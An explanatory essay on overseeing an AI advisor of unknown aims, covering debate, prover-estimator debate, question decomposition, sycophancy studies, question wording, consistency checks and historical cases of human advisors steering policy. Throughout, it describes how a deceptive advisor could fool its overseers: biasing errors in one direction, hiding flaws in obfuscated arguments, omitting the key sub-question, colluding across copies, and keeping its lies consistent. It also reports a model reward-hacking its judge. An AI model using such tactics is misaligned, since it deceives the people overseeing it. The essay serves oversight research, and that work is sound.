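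Some large questions are less fragile. If the tram's cost is the sum of 100 similar items, and each estimate is typically 10% too high or too low, the total is typically off by only 1% because the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. An advisor that wanted the loop could prevent this by making all the errors go in the same direction.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A council can check ten answers, but a detailed engineering argument may have a million steps. If one step is wrong, checking 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

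Debate is an attempt to search more efficiently. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or another AI judges which is right. When one AI splits its claim into parts, its opponent picks the part it thinks is false. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the disagreement to a single library (code that other programs reuse), and then to whether the company runs the version described in the documentation. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

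This works only if the opponent knows where the flaw is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again.

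A similar method works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both

- A
- if A, then F

The first claim is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. An opponent who knows nothing about A can only guess which. The debater can split both claims in the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and only one is false.

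Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a careful judge, because finding a number's factors is so obviously harder than testing whether it is prime. Their physics examples are more worrying because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and the honest arguments were long and complicated too. One honest argument already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest parts, which was probably asking too much.

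Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If a split includes questions that the AI can't answer, the person may combine the replies into a wrong conclusion. Barnes wrote in reply to a comment that people can't always tell such a split from a good one without examining the entire tree of questions.

They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check thoroughly or if it would still hold despite a few mistakes. An asker can therefore ask for a shorter argument, or for one that rests on several independent pieces of evidence.

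### Harmless answers that are dangerous together

Checking each part separately may also miss a danger that comes from combining the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an asker who trusts any message of up to five bits, enough to choose among 32 answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The asker might get the first five bits from one advisor and the other five from another. Together these form a ten-bit message, which the asker never judged to be safe.

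The same thing can happen with ordinary purchases. Suppose a hospital asks one advisor which of 32 products to use on its floors, and another which to use in its drains. Every product is safe when used alone, but if one advisor picks bleach and the other picks an ammonia-based cleaner, mixing them can produce a toxic gas.

The advisors can do this without communicating, as long as each expects the other to supply the missing half. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and scoring each answer, and ending that advisor's episode, before asking for the next answer. A water company looking for a leak in one of 1,024 pipes could first ask which of 32 districts contains the leak. It would read that district's meter, score the answer, and only then ask which of the district's 32 pipes is leaking.

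This method works only if the asker can check the first answer without the second. Someone who has forgotten the ten-digit code to a safe can't test the first five digits without the other five, so they can't score either advisor until both have answered. Scoring answers one at a time also doesn't protect against an advisor that is willing to give up its score. The hospital still needs to consider the two products together before it buys them.

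An advisor can also spread a lie across several figures so that no single one looks suspicious. Suppose the council estimates a tram's benefits by multiplying five figures, such as the number of passengers and the minutes each one saves. If the advisor raises every figure by 5%, the result is 28% too high. To keep the result within 5% of the truth, the council has to check each figure to within about 1%.

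An advisor could even slant its answers to the parts to support its answer to the whole. In the thread under *Contest*, one entrant combined recursive answering with hidden answers. If a random draw hides the advisor's answer to the main question, a person answers that question with the advisor's help on the parts, and software rewards the advisor for matching the person's answer. Wei Dai asked whether the advisor might then choose its partial answers to make the person's main answer easier to predict. An advisor that had predicted "the loop" could exaggerate the cost of the cross-town line so that the person chose the loop. Another commenter replied that the advisor would gain nothing by this if it aimed only to maximize its score on the current question. The asker would have to be confident that training had produced such an advisor.

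### What happened when people tried it

The research group Ought (2020) ran an early test with people. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never read the review. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

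The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 of them true. When the arguments had two levels, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and classified 69% of all the claims correctly. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off points after seeing the results. With other settings, accuracy fell as low as 55%.

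They then examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the less strict settings. In eight of those cases, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. For instance, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned it. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

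In 2021, Wu and colleagues used recursive splitting to summarise whole books. A language model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the entire book.

Much of the recent work is on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts determined the reward. In some runs, the judge saw only the solution. In others, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing against the solution in no more than 150 words.

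Without the critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

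The critic also tried to fool the judge. In a less technical account with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. These debates lasted only two or three turns, so they don't show how the method would handle a flaw hidden among a million steps.

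Debate also needs a competent judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics with several newer models and found that it improved on hearing from a single advisor only when the judge's ability was above a certain threshold.

The outlook is worse when the advisor is far more capable than the asker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four games that test whether a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger AI improved.

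All of this assumes that the debaters want to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that AIs that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before the AIs develop misaligned aims. Someone who opens two copies of a commercial assistant and tells them to argue can't be sure that they are really competing.

### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

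Prover-estimator debate is a more recent attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that part until a person judges the last and smallest claim.

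Suppose the prover claims that a large number has no factors. It divides the possible sizes of the smallest factor into ten equally likely ranges and claims that each range is empty. The estimator runs a quick test, which shows that the number has a factor but not which range contains the smallest one. It can then assign each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true and conclude that exactly one is false.

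If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is zero, and it does no better by saying that 90% is too high. The estimator has consistently rejected the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is.

A dishonest estimator can't safely use the same trick against a true claim. If it lies about the main claim, it must either keep lying until the person exposes it or switch to the truth partway down and give inconsistent probabilities. An honest prover can profit in either case, and because the stakes rise with every round, this profit outweighs any earlier losses.

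Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In symbols, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

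One example is a drug that 200 of 300 studies have found effective. To remove the majority, 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the errors are related, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion completely unreliable.

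The proof also has other conditions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every part of its own argument.
- The person must judge the final claim correctly.
- The parts must be few at each split. Adding one more multiplies the limit on the estimator's computing by about eight.
- Training must lead both AIs to play the game well.

The method rejects true arguments that aren't stable, which is safer than accepting false ones but rules out a great deal. A single bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematics and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. They leave open how to stop a prover from hiding information in its wording of the parts. The first version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

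The first attempt to train AIs this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small Llama models and questions about long passages of text. The prover's parts often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were far weaker than today's best, and their debates were too shallow to test hidden flaws. The result does show that incentives that work in theory may not teach an AI anything.

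### Who writes the sub-questions

In iterated amplification, a person initially splits the question into smaller ones, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might eventually do this too. Letting an advisor of unknown aims split the question would be risky, because it could leave out the smaller question that decides the matter.

Suppose the tram loop would cross an old landfill where the ground is still sinking. The advisor wants the loop, so it proposes the ten questions in the table, none of which is about the ground. It answers all ten truthfully, and the council checks whatever it can and finds no mistakes. Ought's judges failed to notice that evidence was missing, so they would probably have missed this omission too.

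The council can protect itself by writing its own list before it consults the advisor, using records of what went wrong on earlier tram projects. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to split tasks for language models, notes that a list people write in advance makes results more consistent but can't adapt to the particular case. A list based on cities with solid ground, for example, might not mention landfill.

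A compromise is to let advisors add questions but never remove any. The council could ask a system from a different developer what is missing from its list. A bad suggestion would waste some time, but a good one might save the project. The council should also decide how it will combine the answers before it reads them. Otherwise, an advisor that can't remove the question about the ground could still persuade the council that the question hardly matters.

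Putting each question to a separate copy of the advisor makes it harder for the copies to coordinate their answers. But if the questions mention the loop, every copy can tell which answers would favour the project. The council could ask about construction costs on a described route without naming the project, although a capable advisor may recognise the city anyway.

### Questions that don't split well

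*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that splitting a question can fail when the parts are vague or lose their context. For example, an advisor that knows only the length of a tunnel can't allow for the river above it. The council therefore has to weigh the protection it gets from separating the questions against the accuracy it loses.

Sometimes the evidence can't be split into pieces. One of the Ebert reviews that Ought used describes a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver blowing smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence shows much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. A judge who sees only one short quotation can't get that impression.

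Expert knowledge can be just as hard to divide. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may rightly feel that one of them is seriously ill before any test confirms it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident in many answers they couldn't defend in a reasonable time with steps a layperson could check. If an advisor has learned from far more cases than any doctor, some of its best answers may be of this kind. If asked to justify them step by step, it may give an argument that has little to do with how it reached them.

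Decisions that depend on how other people will respond are difficult to break up for a different reason. A government could ask separately what a military alliance would cost, how many troops it would add and how it would affect trade. But a rival country would react to all of these together, and perhaps more to the announcement than to any of them.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial alternative for tasks that are hard to split. Specialists who can't judge the whole answer can still rule out possibilities in their own fields. If an advisor diagnoses a rare illness, a heart specialist may be able to say only that the problem isn't the heart, and a lung specialist that it isn't the lungs. Each judgement narrows the choice and could expose a false diagnosis. But if the true illness lies outside every specialist's field, they may be unable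 to tell whether the advisor's diagnosis is correct, even if all their own judgements are.

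## Wording the question

Suppose a council official asks the advisor about a proposed tram route, "We're keen on the loop. Since it will ease congestion, how do we get it approved soon?" The official has told the advisor which answer the council wants and has treated the doubtful claim that the loop will ease congestion as settled. "Soon" could mean next month or in three years, and the official hasn't ruled out any method of winning approval, including misleading the residents.

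An advisor that has learned to please will tell the official more of what he or she already believes. An advisor with its own aims will learn from the same sentence which claims the council is unlikely to check.

### Assumptions inside the question

The question "Why does the loop ease congestion?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the loop eases congestion. A council that hasn't established this should instead ask, "Would the loop make car journeys through the centre faster, slower or neither?"

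Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much this matters by turning about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions that took the claims for granted to different degrees. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. In the neutral version, the user asks whether it does. In a mild version, the user has heard that it does and wants to know more. In a strong version, the user calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, with its reasoning switched on.

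| Wording | False claims | True claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.0% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mild presupposition | 79.2% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Strong presupposition | 76.4% | 86.1% | 80.2% |

The loaded wording made the model more likely to confirm both true and false claims, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A "yes" is still weaker evidence when the wording helped to produce it. When the user demanded a report confirming the claim, accuracy on false claims fell to 59%, but that demand changes the task as well as the wording.

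The council would be safer taking the doubtful claim out of its question and asking about it separately than telling the advisor to look for false assumptions in every question. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true assumptions, and that a model that checks them badly gives worse answers to ordinary questions.

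### Hints about the answer you want

An official who writes "I think the loop is faster, what do you think?" invites agreement. The official could ask for the same information without the hint by writing "Which of these two routes has the shorter average journey, including the wait?"

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 questions that each had one correct answer, with and without a user's opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned about 20% of the answers they had got right on their own. In science and technology, the share was 11% for questions that three reference models had all answered correctly and 47% for questions that all three had got wrong. An asker's guess therefore does the most harm on hard questions, which are usually the ones worth taking to an advisor.

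A correct suggestion fixed about 53% of the models' wrong answers, so suggesting an answer can help an asker who is usually right. Claiming to be an expert or saying that the answer was for an important project made little difference. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues caution that a model may take this wording as a request to play along with a scenario.

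Researchers can't count errors on debatable questions, so they score replies for flattery and agreement. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then reworded each one as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. Replies to the questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the reworded versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the reworded versions, convictions produced the most sycophancy and plain statements the least. Two AI systems scored the replies, and each conversation lasted only one turn.

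The same study tested a remedy in which one model rewrote the user's statement as a question and another answered it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A council can do the same by having someone with no stake in the tram write the question.

Newer models have learned to resist some hints but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowed them to reply only yes or no. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 percentage points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the user wrote "maybe?" instead of "right?", it agreed 14 points more often than with the neutral question. And when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it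 rose in 105 of the 106 models. (Dubois and colleagues' figure is also 24, but it measures something else.)

Softening an opinion is an unreliable way to neutralise it. On factual questions, opinions that the user was unsure about had the least effect. But on personal decisions, 103 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Parikh notes that the difference in meaning may explain part of this gap, since a model can accept that either name might be better. Leaving the opinion out avoids the problem, but a capable advisor may still guess it from other clues. None of these experiments tested an advisor that deliberately exploits a hint.

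### Words that leave the meaning to the advisor

In February 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. In their memorandum, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" but gave no percentage.

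The word "success" was almost as vague as "fair". The exiles were to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. If Cuban troops drove them out, they were to join guerrillas in the mountains, which the Chiefs wrote would not be a complete failure. The Chiefs also warned that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually overcome the beachhead. Both advocates and opponents of the invasion could find support in the memorandum.

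The exiles landed that April at the Bay of Pigs and lost within three days. The Chiefs had assessed an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, so the defeat doesn't prove their estimate wrong. No outcome could have proved it wrong, because nobody had said what "fair" meant.

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s, agreed with his colleagues to describe a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed giving such words fixed ranges, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

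An advisor with aims of its own could use a phrase like "serious possibility" to encourage one reader and alarm another without telling either of them anything false. A proper scoring rule can't penalise the phrase either, because it needs a number. Instead of "Will the plan succeed?", a president could ask:

- What is the probability, as a percentage, that the force will still hold the beachhead 30 days after landing if there is no uprising and no reinforcement?
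- What is the probability if there is an uprising in the first week?

A precise definition can also mislead. The exiles might have held the beach for 30 days and still failed to remove Castro, so a president who saw only those percentages could have become confident about the wrong thing. Whoever defines the term has to check that it describes what the decision depends on.

### Missing limits on time and effort

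The question "Is there a serious risk that this river will flood the town?" has no correct answer until someone specifies a time period. If the chance is 2% each year and the years are independent, it is 2% for next year and 64% for the next fifty years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Both figures are true, so an advisor can quote the larger one if it wants the town to build a flood wall, or the smaller one if it doesn't. The town should ask for the chance that water will reach the high street before a given date.

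A question can also lack a stopping point. "Find every fault in this program" gives the advisor a reason to search indefinitely. "Spend at most one hour of computing time, list the faults you have found, and say which files you didn't examine" sets a stopping point and lets the advisor report that the job is incomplete. As with the 100 kWh proposal, wording alone can't enforce the limit, so the operator should also set it on the machine.

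### Asking how to reach a goal

A hospital that asks "How do we get every emergency patient seen within four hours?" specifies a result but not a method. One way to meet the target is to keep patients waiting in ambulances outside, so that the four hours start later. Michael Wilson's 2005 objection applies here, because a hospital that carries out such a plan lets the advisor pursue the target through its staff.

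Adding "without harming patients" to the question helps a little, but the hospital would have to list everything else it cares about, and its staff would probably forget something. The hospital does better if its staff choose the methods and ask the advisor only to predict the results: "For each of these five changes, what would happen to the average wait, measured from the ambulance's arrival, and to deaths within 30 days?"

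The drawback is that nobody will hear about a sixth change that would have worked better. If the hospital needs ideas, it can ask which methods other hospitals have tried and published results for. Even the worst answer is then likely to be something people have survived before.

### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). A NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing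 all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a colleague had said it was up to them to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, they had to show that a launch was safe. Bob Lund, the vice president who had presented the engineers' advice and then changed his position, described the same reversal: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, explained that they couldn't prove all the seals would fail because five of them did not.

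Accounts differ on how much this mattered. In testimony read back at a hearing of the Presidential Commission, another engineer said NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature was a more serious concern than Thiokol had said. But Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the discussion, said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. The manager who was appalled had also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

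Suppose the engineers had put the risk of a failed seal at 10%. Nobody could then have proved either that the launch was safe or that it would fail. In such cases, the decision depends entirely on which side has to prove its case.

| What NASA asks for | What Thiokol can prove at a 10% risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the seals will fail | Nothing | Launch |
| Proof that the seals will hold | Nothing | Wait for warmer weather |

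Whether to ask for proof of danger or proof of safety matters more when the advisor's aims are unknown, because it can withhold a proof. If NASA requires proof of danger to cancel a launch, a hostile advisor can cause a disaster by reporting that it found none, but if NASA requires proof of safety to proceed, the advisor can only delay the launch. The asker should therefore decide in advance to take the less harmful option if the advisor gives no proof.

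Sometimes waiting is the more dangerous option. A town below a cracked dam should evacuate without waiting for proof that the dam will burst. When acting and waiting could both do serious harm, it is better to ask how likely each harm is and compare how bad they would be. If losing a shuttle would be 100 times as bad as delaying its launch by a day, launching on time makes sense only if the delay would reduce the risk of loss by less than one percentage point.

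### Asking the same thing in different ways

An asker can look for errors by asking related questions in separate conversations and comparing the answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) describes ten such checks. The table applies five of them to the tram.

| Check | Questions | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the tram open by the end of 2030? Will it fail to open by then? | The two chances add up to 100% |
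| Paraphrase | Will it open by the end of 2030? Will it carry its first passengers before 2031? | The two chances are equal |
| Consequence | Will it open by the end of 2029? By the end of 2030? | The first chance is no higher than the second |
| Condition | Will it open by the end of 2030? If so, will it be full at rush hour in 2032? Will both happen? | If the first two are 60% and 50%, the third is 30% |
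| Evidence | Will it be full in 2032? What if it opens by the end of 2030, and what if it doesn't? | If the chances are 50% after opening in time and 10% otherwise, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% |

Suppose the advisor gives the tram a 70% chance of opening by the end of 2030 and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of not opening by then. The two probabilities add up to 120%, when they should add up to 100%. If the advisor were willing to bet at those odds, someone could sell it one ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the tram opens in time, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens.

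The council can detect an error before 2030. If the true chance of opening in time is *q*, the errors in the two answers are |0.7 − *q*| and |0.5 − (1 − *q*)|, which add up to at least 0.2 for every value of *q*. At least one answer is therefore wrong by ten percentage points or more, though the council can't tell which one from this check.

Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, but their rules give more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. The chances that an event will and won't happen should total 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, and so do answers of 1% and 89%. The second pair scores more than five times worse, because one answer puts the event's chance at 1% and the other implies 11%. The method tolerates small gaps, since even a good forecaster may say 48% one day and 50% the next.

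A contradiction between two answers proves that at least one is wrong only if both describe the same situation. In the example of the bank with two self-consistent forecasts, the newspaper could publish either a 90% chance of a run or a 90% chance of no run, and the published forecast would be correct. The asker should therefore say in both questions who will read the answer.

The council can also swap the options. It can ask, "Is the loop better than the cross-town line?" and separately, "Is the cross-town line better than the loop?" If the advisor says yes to both, it is agreeing with the wording instead of comparing the routes.

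Passing these checks is much weaker evidence. Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent only on the checks used for the adjustment, and they did not become more accurate. In the tram example, the council could average the 70% with the 50% implied by the other answer, but it would have no reason to think that the resulting 60% is right.

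An advisor that lies can also keep its answers consistent. Suppose it believes the tram has an 80% chance of opening in time but wants the council to abandon the project. It can answer every question as if the building contractor were about to go bankrupt, giving a 40% chance of opening in time, a 60% chance of failing to, and matching figures for everything else. These answers pass all five checks because the checks compare the answers only with one another, not with the contractor's finances.

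The council can make such a story harder to maintain by also asking questions whose answers it can look up. It could ask why the chance is only 40% and, if the advisor blames the contractor, how much the contractor owes and when the debt is due. The advisor must then contradict the published accounts, give a different reason, or base its story on something the council can't check.

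## Asking for policy advice: how human advisors have steered decisions

Governments have long relied on human advisors who know more than they do. A minister usually can't check a scientist's calculations, and the scientist may favour a particular policy. Such an advisor can usually steer the decision without lying, by choosing which facts to mention, how to describe them, or which alternatives to present.

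### True statements that change decisions

Framing is the choice of description, comparison or default used to present a given set of facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the United States acted. One group read about two programmes described by lives saved, and another read about the same programmes described by deaths.

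| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Every number is true in both versions. An advisor who wants the minister to gamble only has to write about deaths.

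Medical training doesn't prevent this. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 238 patients and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read that of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read how many had died by each point.

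Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the outcomes were given as survival rates, 18% chose radiation. When the same outcomes were given as death rates, 44% did. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Radiation's advantage evidently seems larger when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than when it is described as raising survival from 90% to 100%.

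Some of this framing effect may come from confusion about the figures. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the experiment with 150 students, and the share who chose surgery fell from 81% to 20% when the figures described deaths. But some students hadn't realised that the figures were running totals, so they added up the deaths from surgery (10 during treatment, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five) and got 108 out of 100. When the researchers gave the new deaths in each period (10, 22 and 34), the framing effect disappeared. Macchi and Zulato also quote a smaller effect from the 1982 study, with 75% choosing surgery in one version and 58% in the other. That study varied more than the framing, which may explain why the published figures differ.

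*Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than death. The evidence from real decisions is weaker. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting followed 100 patients deciding on breast cancer treatment and found no significant effect of framing. However, the patients' doctors tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in framing to compare.

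An asker can deal with this kind of framing fairly easily by requesting separate figures for survivors and deaths in each period. Fixing the number of dates in advance also helps, because Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found that the amount of data shown also changes preferences.

Presenting two decisions separately is harder to guard against. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When another group saw the combined figures, everyone chose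 the better pair. A cabinet that approves a spending plan in March and a borrowing plan in May could make the same mistake, and an advisor who drafts both papers could cause it deliberately.

### Who chooses the options

Agenda control is the power to decide which options or questions people consider. In Oregon, for example, school officials proposed a budget, and local voters could only accept or reject it. If voters rejected every proposal, the district got a fallback budget, set under the state constitution, that was often too small to keep the schools open.

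Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $900 per pupil and dislikes a dollar too much as strongly as a dollar too little. If the fallback is $700, this voter will accept anything up to $1,100. If the fallback is $400, officials can ask for $1,400. A worse fallback lets officials get more, even though the voter's wishes haven't changed.

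Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) tested this in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, using 111 Oregon districts that voted in 1971. They estimated that schools needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to stay open. Officials in districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials in districts just above it did. Voters also acted as if state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, did not exist. This raised proposed spending by about 30%, because officials could add the aid to the budget without cutting local taxes.

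Rejecting a budget achieved little. In the 42 districts where voters rejected the first budget, officials resubmitted 16 unchanged and three with increases. Every district passed a budget within four votes.

Oregon later changed the fallback so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the officials' power to win large budgets by threatening something worse. An asker can limit the advisor's power in the same way by choosing a tolerable fallback in case he or she rejects all of the advisor's proposals.

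A tolerable fallback protects decision-makers less when an advisor can keep proposing new packages. Suppose three committee members are dividing £100 million among their districts. The chair has no vote but makes all the proposals, and wants the money for a pet project. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Chair's project | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
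| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 51 | 0 | 1 | 48 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C |

A majority gains at every step, and the chair ends up with almost everything. These members look only at the next vote, but looking further ahead might not save them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in its model the proposer gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when voters anticipate later proposals. The result requires a wide range of possible policies, such as the many ways to divide a sum of money. If the committee allowed only one proposal, the best the chair could do in whole millions would be to offer B and C £34 million each and keep £32 million.

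### Lindemann and the bombing of German housing

In early 1942, the British government was deciding how much of its war effort to put into heavy bombers rather than the army and navy. Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's friend and the government's leading scientific adviser. On 30 March, he sent Churchill a short memorandum on what bombing could achieve.

Lindemann's memorandum consisted mostly of multiplication. Each ton of bombs dropped on a British city had made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each new bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit built-up areas, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Only 22 million people lived in Germany's 58 largest towns. Lindemann added that losing a home seemed to damage morale more than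 losing friends or even relatives, and that there was little doubt the bombing would break the people's spirit.

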